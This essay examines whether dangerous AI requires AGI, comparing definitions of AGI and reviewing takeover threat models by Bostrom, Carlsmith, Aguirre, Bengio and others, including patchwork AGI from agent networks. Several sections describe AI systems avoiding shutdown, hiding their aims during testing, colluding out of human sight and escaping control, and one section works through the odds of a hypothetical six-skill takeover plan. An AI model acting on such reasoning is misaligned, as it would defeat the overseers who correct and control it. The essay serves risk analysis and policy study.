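# Does Dangerous AI Require Artificial General Intelligence?

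## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable person. Several companies say they intend to build it, and many plans for AI safety and national security treat its arrival as the start of the gravest dangers. Whether this is right depends on what a system must be able to do to cause a catastrophe.

Three systems illustrate the question of whether only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause a catastrophe. The first is a model that proposes chemical compounds and can do nothing else. The second is a network of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools) that divides a large job among its members, each of which can do little beyond its own piece. The third is a single system that can do any job people do at a computer or over the phone, including running a company.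 Only the third is AGI as the term is usually understood. But the chemistry model might propose a poison to someone who already has a laboratory, and the network might break into a power grid that no member could breach alone.

The molecule model is specialised AI, also known as narrow AI, which works in one domain and has little ability outside it. Such a system can still be extremely good at what it does. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates it as better at this than the world's top scientists. Generality refers only to the range of tasks a system can do, not to how well it does them.

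Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, or large organisations of people, across a very broad range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines it as AI that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well, but it does not qualify because the definition requires superhuman ability in virtually every domain.

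Sources disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a group that evaluates AI models, sets it at expert level on the vast majority of non-physical work, including projects that last months. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top experts at essentially everything, which no human does. These differences help explain why some experts place AGI decades away while others think it is already here.

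### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. Measuring this would take a list of the work that people pay for and a comparison between the system and the people who now do that work. The charter provides neither. It also leaves unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts, though Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics team in 2021 that physical work was not the focus. They like that economic value offers a yardstick, but they object that some parts of intelligence have no clear price and that law or custom may keep a system out of work it could do well.

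OpenAI has lately used the term "AGI" more loosely than its charter does. When it launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). That description provides no way to test whether a system is AGI.

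Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows rank skill from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (Superhuman). An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it is far better at a few. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they wrote short essays at Competent level but did most other tasks at Emerging level. They rated AlphaFold as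 a Superhuman narrow system.

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks count as "most" and how many a system must pass, and they propose no benchmark. They expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people have gaps too. This makes it much easier to refuse a rating than to grant one. A tester can refuse by finding things that people typically do and the system cannot, but granting a rating takes a large test suite to which testers keep adding new tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality because, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the grid's columns treat breadth as something a system either has or lacks.

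Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the way psychologists test people. They ask for a system at least as versatile and as proficient, across the whole range of mental abilities, as an adult with a good education. To spell that out they borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and breaks each one into narrower abilities with sample tasks. The total is a plain sum:

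$$\text{AGI score}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i,\qquad 0\le s_i\le 10$$

A score of 100 is AGI. Graders mark the tasks by hand with the best tests they can find, so two graders may disagree. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) came out like this:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
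| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for storage means that neither model could retain what it learned from one day to the next. Retrieval, on a separate row, covers how fluently and accurately a model recalls what it learned in training. Both models lost marks for making things up.

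A plain sum can hide a zero of that kind. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence needs adequacy in every domain, and it combines the domain scores using an adjustable exponent that sets how far strength in one can offset weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a sum can hide such a weakness and recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

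The profile is probably the more useful of the two for judging danger. Amnesia would severely hamper a system running a company for a year, but it would hardly affect one writing attack code in an afternoon.

### How one system gets different verdicts

GPT-5's column in the table shows jagged capabilities, meaning that a system excels at some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the example of models in 2024 that could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". When a system's capabilities are this uneven, whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition used.

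Suppose a system has full marks in nine of the ten abilities and none in memory storage. Its owner compensates with software that loads the files, messages and instructions it needs at the start of every session. The system then does most desk jobs without supervision and better than the people who hold them. If desk jobs make up most economically valuable work, the system meets OpenAI's definition. Its AGI score is 90, so Hendrycks and colleagues would say it is not AGI. Its place on the grid is unclear, because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, and a grader would have to decide whether reading stored notes counts as learning.

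Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They expect the notebook to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If it does, the system wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition either. So this disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about the empirical question of how much a system with no lasting memory can do with a notebook.

A system can also qualify as AGI under the other two definitions but not under OpenAI's. If it matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, it has an AGI score of 100, and if it reaches the median of skilled adults on most tasks, it is Competent AGI. It need not outperform a tax lawyer at tax law or do anything without a prompt. OpenAI's definition requires better performance and more autonomy. Morris and colleagues think it corresponds to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, and they put autonomy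 on a separate scale because a capable system need not act alone. The AGI score is vaguer about autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which checks a strong claim of AGI against several families of definition, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performance on request is enough.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a real example of the notebook problem. The test puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when the test software let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard setup, which wipes that reasoning after every move. Whether this is human-level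 performance depends on whether the retained reasoning counts as part of the system or the memory has to be inside the model. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps and is much closer to what OpenAI's charter is about.

Better tests might narrow these gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities. A better test of cognition would still not settle whether to test cognition or paid work.

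### Order, capability and risk

"Does dangerous AI require AGI?" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

The order question is whether AGI must come before superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligence beats large organisations at virtually every task, so it can also do most tasks as well as one person and would itself count as AGI. Strict scoring allows an exception, since a superintelligence with no sense of rhythm would get 99 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' system, one short of AGI. It remains open whether there will be a period of human-level machines in which people could learn to manage them. That period could be short. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

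The capability question is whether a highly capable system must be general. If "highly capable" means best in the world at one thing, AlphaFold shows that it need not be. The dispute is about work that seems to draw on many abilities together, such as directing a research programme. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that complex cognitive tasks rarely use one ability in isolation, which is some evidence that such work requires a general system. This evidence is limited, because a system could combine the abilities that one job needs and still lack most of the others.

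Security planners care most about the risk question, which is whether catastrophic security risks require AGI or something beyond it. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out multi-stage campaigns against power grids, financial systems or defence networks. METR writes more cautiously that the dangers of AGI could emerge from earlier systems "to lesser degrees". This is not very reassuring, because a lesser pandemic can still be a catastrophe. Morris and colleagues link the kind of risk to a system's level. Below Expert AGI, and for all narrow systems, they expect harm to stem mostly from what people do with AI, and they place the most extreme risks at Exceptional AGI and above. They add that the order in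 which a system acquires skills may matter, because strong chemical engineering skills could be dangerous in a system that does not yet have strong ethical reasoning.

A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A virologist might answer yes on order, believing that superintelligence has to come by way of AGI, but no on risk, because a specialised tool for designing pathogens could kill millions before either exists. An engineer might answer no on order, expecting AI that improves AI to go straight from today's jagged systems to superintelligence, and still answer yes on risk, thinking that nothing less general could get past a government's defences. Someone can also hold that highly capable systems must be general but deny that a catastrophe needs one, because a malicious user can supply whatever skills the tool lacks.

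The question concerns four kinds of security risk. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, such as an attack on a hospital network or the release of a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. Conflict between states could break out if one country seemed about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and its rivals acted first to prevent it. Gradual loss of human influence could happen without any attack or revolt, if people hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

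Researchers and policy writers hold four main positions on whether such risks require AGI. Some argue that general intelligence is what makes AI dangerous, since a system must plan and adapt across many domains to overcome people trying to stop it. Others think groups of limited systems are enough, because agents that each fall short of AGI could together amount to it, which is known as patchwork AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* represents a third view, that a few specialised skills are enough, above all expert cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A fourth group considers AGI the wrong measure of danger because the concept is too vague to mark when governments and companies should act.

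## The case that general intelligence is what makes AI dangerous

When a factory robot malfunctions, someone cuts the power. The robot may do terrible damage first, but it doesn't try to stop that person. People who think general intelligence is what makes AI dangerous worry about a system that could foresee being shut down and prevent it. Such a system would have to be good at many things, because people could try to stop it by unplugging it, changing its passwords, freezing its bank accounts or sending soldiers to the data centre.

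### Bostrom's argument from strategic ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known form in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reconstruct the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. The argument begins with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. These include staying switched on, acquiring money and computing power, and improving one's own abilities. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent more computers, and it can't prove anything once someone switches it off. It therefore has some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though its goal is harmless.

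Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding plans that achieve a goal, and having that skill does not determine what the goal is. If he is right, developers cannot assume that a system will become kind because it is very capable.

Breadth matters because an AI with a reason to seek power also needs the ability to get it. The superintelligence Bostrom has in mind might spread misinformation, invent new weapons or make a fortune on the stock market, and people who blocked one of these routes would still face the others. That would make it much harder to contain than an AI that was brilliant only at trading stocks. It might also behave well during development and turn on people only after they had deployed it, so a good record in testing would be weak evidence of safety.

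The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for planning skill but deny that planning skill alone would threaten humanity. They think that would take a richer general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They expect a system with that ability to seek ethical coherence, so it might give up a monstrous goal. In their view, danger requires general intelligence, but general intelligence also brings some safety. Bales and colleagues answer that people with every human capacity for reflection have threatened large parts of humanity. This shows that a capacity for reflection can coexist with dangerous goals, but it is poor evidence of how often the two would coexist in AI systems, whose goals depend on how people train them.

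Bales and colleagues also argue that Bostrom's argument requires only a system that is very good at tasks that help it gain power, which they call "supercapability", rather than a single, unified general intelligence. They add that AI could also become powerful if huge numbers of cheap copies cooperated, or if people handed power over, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. The case for generality therefore depends on how many different tasks an AI must do well to gain and keep power.

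### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assesses the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The systems that worry him meet three conditions.

Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means this model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person can what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and it would use those predictions in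 its plans.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request may lack agentic planning, because writing a plan is different from choosing one's actions to further an objective.

Carlsmith requires planning and strategic awareness because he is concerned with systems that would resist correction. An AI system that does not seek power can also do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. In this respect it is like radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He finds it hard to see how people would fail to contain such harm before it reached an existential scale.

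He makes his conditions weaker than AGI or superintelligence so as not to miss anything dangerous, and he accepts that some systems that meet them might pose little threat. "Some tasks" can be a short list, and several smaller systems working together can meet the conditions. He thinks a system that excels at one kind of science but cannot hack, persuade, invest or plan a war would be much less dangerous than a more general system, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that a specialized system that plans and has strategic awareness could still be very dangerous. One skilled at hacking could copy itself from computer to computer, and one skilled in science could design a new virus.

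Strategic awareness nevertheless requires broad knowledge, even in a system with only one outstanding skill. To work out the consequences of being switched off, a system has to know something about its owners, the building that houses its servers, the law, and who else might run a copy of it. Such knowledge alone doesn't amount to AGI, which requires competence as well as understanding. Carlsmith's account therefore supports the claim that a takeover requires general understanding, but leaves open whether it requires AGI.

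### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he sees the danger in systems with a high degree of all three. Autonomy means acting independently, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. When he wrote, he thought only humans combined all three. AlphaFold was highly competent but narrow, and chatbots were general but needed a person to direct them.

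His main reason is that breadth makes a system hard to predict. Nobody can foresee a top chess program's next move, but it will certainly be a chess move, and a tester can check it against the rules. With a general-purpose model, even the range of possible actions is uncertain, so nobody can write out a full list to test against. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, for example, and it developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. A person who has to approve each action may catch such surprises, but if the system is autonomous, people may find out only afterwards.

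Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, describes two ways people could lose control. A system might take power because power helps with its task. Companies pursuing profit acquire political influence and undermine research showing that their products are harmful, and an AI system told to make money or reduce pollution could do similar things much faster. People might also give power away because they are competing with one another. A chief executive whose rivals rely on AGI for decisions has to rely on it too, and because its advice keeps turning out well, the executive's job shrinks to approving it. Generality matters a great deal here, because a company is unlikely to let a system run the business if it can do only part of the job.

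Aguirre is less clear about where the danger begins. All three properties come in degrees, and he gives no figure for how much generality an autonomous expert hacker would need to enter the danger zone. The chapter also lists catastrophes that involve no loss of control, such as terrorists using AI to cause harm with biological or chemical weapons, and Aguirre thinks existing systems are already causing many of the harms on his list. The three-part test behind his policy proposals is better for identifying systems that could escape control than for identifying everything that could cause a catastrophe.

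### Why a specialised system would struggle to escape

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that specialised programs already outdo people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images, but think such programs are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. In their rough sketch, a rogue superintelligence might plan carefully, gather resources and skills, then gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. A program that reads scans cannot begin to do any of this, because nothing in it represents the server it runs on or the people who could switch that server off.

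Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a much more capable specialist from escaping by choosing a field that gives it no expertise in persuasion or hacking. A safe general model with no goals of its own, such as the Scientist AI they propose, could write the specialist's training data. Even if the specialist were superhuman in its field, developers would have strong assurance that it could not escape by itself.

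Bengio and colleagues say "by itself" because they allow two exceptions. First, specialised agents that try to preserve themselves might collude if they have complementary skills, such as hacking and persuasion. Nobody would have to program them to do this, since cooperating is the rational choice for both agents if it helps each reach its goals more easily at people's expense. Second, a specialised system might find a way to build more capable versions of itself. Even if it knew only AI research, the systems it built might have broader abilities.

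To collude, each agent still has to pursue goals, recognise that the other would be useful and communicate with it, ideally without people noticing. Two protein predictors could not do this. So the exception applies to agents whose strongest skills are narrow but which also have something like Carlsmith's agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Bengio and colleagues also explain why the most capable systems tend to be general. Learning systems improve when they train on a wide variety of tasks, because what they learn in one field helps them reason by analogy in another. Carlsmith adds some commercial reasons. A general system copes better when the work changes, a customer has only one system to store and coordinate, and there may be too little data to train a specialised system directly for a job such as designing a railway. If they are right, the most dangerous systems will probably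 be general because of how companies build AI, even if a specialised system could in principle do as much harm. That could change if someone found a cheaper way to train very strong specialised systems.

Long-term planning is another obstacle to a takeover. Bengio and colleagues expect any plan to take control of humanity to be complex and slow, and in early 2025 they noted that models rivalled good programmers only on jobs of a few hours. That evidence is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI run that translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. But translating code involves no opponent, so this is only partial evidence that AI could outmanoeuvre people.

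Even so, Bengio and colleagues say there may be no definite "AGI moment", and that risk may instead increase steadily as particular abilities such as persuasion and hacking improve.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence. If superintelligence can come only after AGI, then AGI is a natural warning point, and possibly the last stage at which people could still prepare. On this order question, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026, since revised) gives the most detailed account of the path from AGI to superintelligence.

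They treat intelligence as a continuum and take their inspiration from a theoretical score devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over every task that a computer could simulate, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent can be expected to do at that task. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but a system like AlphaFold falls short of superintelligence by this measure because excelling at one task adds very little to a sum over all of them.

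For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would also finish its work at least ten times faster than the groups of experts it outperforms. It could consist of millions of copies of one system working in parallel. A system that matched experts across the board without surpassing them would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. They describe four routes from one to the other:

- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computing power and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. It is unclear how much ability this would buy, and high-quality human text may run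 out later this decade.
- **New methods.** Researchers might replace today's way of building models with something quite different. This is the hardest route to forecast.
- **Groups.** Many AGI agents could divide up work in, say, a fully automated corporation and solve problems that no member could solve alone. Researchers understand poorly how such abilities emerge in complex systems.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds it up further. Growth could explode or soon fizzle out, and there is no historical precedent from which to tell.

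These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. Scaling alone might produce superintelligence even if each system stayed at human level. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running at many times today's speed, would amount to superintelligence.

Their map starts at AGI, however, so it doesn't show whether the developments it describes require AGI. Recursive improvement, for example, could begin before AGI. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and think it plausible that current models already help produce better training data for their successors. A self-improving specialist in AI research would presumably reach human-level breadth before superintelligence, which includes that breadth. But that stage might last only a few weeks and occur inside one company, which would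 make AGI a poor warning point. Groups of agents could also form before any member is an AGI, which is the idea behind patchwork AGI.

### An illustration with six skills

A made-up example helps to show how much of the argument survives. Suppose an AI system's plan to seize power needs six skills: hiding its aims, breaking into computers, copying itself, raising money, planning over many months and persuading officials. It has a 0.9 chance of succeeding with each of the first five but only a 0.05 chance with persuasion. The plan fails if any step fails. If success at one step leaves the odds at the others unchanged, which is what independence means, the chances multiply:

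$$P=0.9^5\times q$$

where $q$ is the chance that the persuasion works. The system could live with its weakness, hire a human lobbyist who succeeds 60% of the time, or become as good at persuasion as at everything else.

| Persuasion | $q$ | Plan succeeds if steps are independent | Possible range without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own, weak | 0.05 | 3% | 0–5% |
| Bought in | 0.6 | 35% | 10–60% |
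| The system's own, strong | 0.9 | 53% | 40–90% |

The steps are unlikely to be independent in practice. A system that judges people and situations well may succeed at several steps together, which raises the chance of overall success, while a failed break-in that alerts the defenders makes every later step harder. The last column of the table gives the range that covers all such cases. The upper limit is the success rate of the weakest step, and the lower limit applies when failures overlap as little as possible. Weak persuasion ranks last in every case. The ranges for the other two options overlap, so their order depends on how the steps affect one another.

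A single serious weakness can cripple a system acting alone, however good its other skills are. This is the best reason to think that a takeover requires a broad range of skills. The longer the plan, the more reliable each step must be. Aguirre points out that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed just half the time.

But the system only needs to be good at the skills in the plan. A system with all six could be hopeless at music, law and most office work, and it would still succeed 53% of the time without being AGI. It might also find a plan that needs no persuasion, which would raise its chances to 59%. If a system was weak at persuasion but could try it 20 times without anyone noticing the failures, at least one attempt would work about 64% of the time, and the whole plan would work about 38% of the time. Unnoticed retries are more realistic for guessing passwords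 than for bribing officials, since an official who refuses may call the police.

Hiring help only partly makes up for the weakness, because hiring takes skill too. The system has to find the lobbyist, pay for the work, judge its quality and conceal its purpose. If the system managed all of this only half the time, the plan's chance of success would fall from 35% to about 18%. This favours the view that a takeover needs general ability, although people who knowingly sided with the system could manage much of this for it.

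The argument is much weaker for misuse. Suppose human attackers have five of the six skills but lack the last, which might be designing a pathogen. A specialised tool that raises their chance of success at this step from 5% to 90% raises the whole plan's chance from 3% to 53%. The tool needs no goals, strategic awareness or skill outside its field, because the attackers supply the rest. For example, the people who built Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, supplied the understanding of politics and war that the worm lacked.

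Generality does affect who could carry out such an attack. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of the six steps would succeed less than 2% of the time. A specialised tool that raised the chance at one step to 90% would bring the overall chance to only about 3%, whereas a general system that did so at all six would bring it to 53%.

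## The case that groups of limited systems are enough

Some researchers expect AI to become general through many limited systems that each do part of the work, much as hospital staff carry out a heart transplant. The surgeon needs an anaesthetist, someone to run the heart-lung machine and laboratory staff to match the donor, and none of them could do the others' jobs. If these researchers are right, a government that watches for a single system with human-level breadth could miss AGI when it arrives.

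### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) starts from the services that AI companies sell, such as translation, image recognition and search. Each service performs a bounded task. A translation job, for example, ends once the text is translated. Drexler expected such services to multiply until, together, they could do almost any task far better than people can. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

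The most important service is the one that develops new services. If a customer requests a task that no existing system can do, one system interprets the request, others propose designs and ask the customer to clarify, and others build the new system, test it, monitor it after release and upgrade it. None of the systems involved in development has to be able to do the new task. The general ability belongs to the whole process, which can produce a specialized system whenever someone needs one.

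Drexler argues that if advances in AI gradually automate every human task, they will also automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each gain will speed up the work that leads to the next. In 2019 he pointed to programs that already searched for better neural network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. He thought that even partial automation would make a large difference by letting people test their ideas faster.

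In Drexler's model, the technology improves, but each product can stay fixed after its release. This differs from the older idea of an AI that rewrites itself. For example, one AI system could build another that translates, and neither would need the other's abilities.

He argues that AGI agents need not come before superintelligent capabilities. He considers an agent that transforms itself strictly harder to build than a set of services that automate AI research, so developers would probably have the services first. The first AGI agent would then arrive in a world that already had superintelligent-level services, including security services that could help contain it. On this view, AGI would come too late to be a good warning of superintelligent capabilities.

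That answer depends on counting only single agents as AGI. The subtitle of Drexler's report describes the services themselves as general intelligence. If a whole set of services can count as AGI, it would be AGI by the time it was superintelligent.

Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the claim that intelligent systems will tend to seek power. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating one page in the next two seconds. Such a system would have no use for money and little reason to resist shutdown, even if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. This is a good argument about individual services but a weaker one about groups of them, as Drexler acknowledges. He thinks organisations can be drawn towards goals such as acquiring resources, and he wants more research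 into how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. He also warns that the services could help malicious users and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

### How a patchwork might become AGI

By late 2025, many AI products were agents that could pass work to one another. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a network of such agents might become an AGI before any single agent does. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they call the network version patchwork AGI.

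The hypothesis starts from the premise that agents have complementary skills because they differ in their training data, tools and scaffolding, the software that sets the steps a model follows. Scaffolding often makes an agent better at one kind of work and worse at others. For example, a developer may make a contract-checking agent follow a fixed legal checklist, which would be useless for planning a holiday.

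Delegation turns these differences into an advantage. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or splits it into pieces until each piece has a suitable agent. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
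3. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce the report even though no member could do so alone.

Agents also have to find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues name two shared protocols that let them do this, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Without a shared protocol, a programmer has to connect each pair of agents separately, which would take 4,950 connections for a network of 100. A new agent that uses the network's protocol can offer its skills to all the others as soon as it joins. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

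The reason to expect such a network, rather than one model that does everything, is mostly economic. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would therefore support many specialised models and the software that directs jobs to them. How fast the network grows depends on how hard agents are for businesses to adopt. Firms took a long time to reorganise around electricity and computers, and if agents are as hard to adopt, the network will stay sparse. If common standards make adoption almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

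A network of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, by adding skills one at a time, or suddenly. For example, a network might already contain every skill needed for most office work but assign jobs badly. If someone then introduces a much better coordinating agent, the network may gain a wide range of abilities in a week, although no specialist has improved. A patchwork doesn't need a coordinator, however. Agents could buy skills from one another, and prices would direct work to whichever agent did it best, as they do in human markets.

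A network of AI agents could become an AGI without anyone noticing. A company that deliberately assembled an AGI from modules could test it and add safeguards along the way, but a network that forms by itself has no owner to do this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange large amounts of information. The change may have no clear starting point, so the trend could matter more than any threshold.

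*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that developers who test models in isolation underestimate the models' abilities and risks. That is plausible, but the financial report is a weak example of it. Agent D can run code and Agent C can read filings because someone gave them different tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could probably write the whole report. The example shows that a group can do more than a member with restricted tools, but not that limited minds can add up to a general one.

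### What the formal work proves

Two mathematical papers from 2026 address parts of the hypothesis. One is about whether a group of specialists can learn more efficiently than a single general model, and the other is about when a group counts as one agent.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of specialised agents are a better route to AGI than making one model ever larger. They suppose that real tasks fall into $K$ separate families. A single model trained on all of them ends up with one compromise setting, so it does worse on each family than a specialist would, a problem they call the Average Trap. Their proof assumes that the families divide cleanly, that their best settings differ and that the error behaves simply near each specialist's best setting.

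They then compare how fast the error falls as the number of training examples, $N$, grows. Let $D$ be the number of dimensions that the single model has to cover, meaning roughly the number of independent ways in which its inputs can vary. Each specialist has to cover far fewer, at most $d_{\max}$. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

$$E_{\text{single}}\approx N^{-1/D},\qquad E_{\text{group}}\approx K\,N^{-1/d_{\max}}$$

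Suppose there are ten specialists, with $D=20$ and $d_{\max}=5$. With a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.50 and the group's is higher, at 0.63. With ten billion, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the group's is only 0.10. The group's error is multiplied by ten, the number of specialists, but it falls faster as examples are added. Liao and colleagues describe this as exponentially faster decay. Strictly, both errors fall as powers of $N$. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the group's lower dimension gives it an exponential saving in examples.

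The result assumes that something sends each task to the right specialist almost every time. Liao and colleagues show that this gets harder as the number of specialists rises, so beyond some optimal number, adding more makes the system worse. They extend the result from simple routing to chains and networks of agents, but only for networks in which errors stay under control as they pass from one agent to the next.

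More importantly, the comparison builds the division of tasks into the group but gives the single model no information about it. A large neural network might discover the division during training. Some models already contain separate "experts" and a component that chooses among them, and Liao and colleagues accept that these exploit the same advantage. The mathematics therefore supports specialisation more than it supports separate agents. It also leaves out the benefit that Bengio and colleagues emphasise, that learning one field can help a model reason about another. If that benefit outweighs the conflict between tasks, the single model could perform better. The proof also does not show that a group reaches AGI, because the error can fall without the specialists covering most cognitive tasks.

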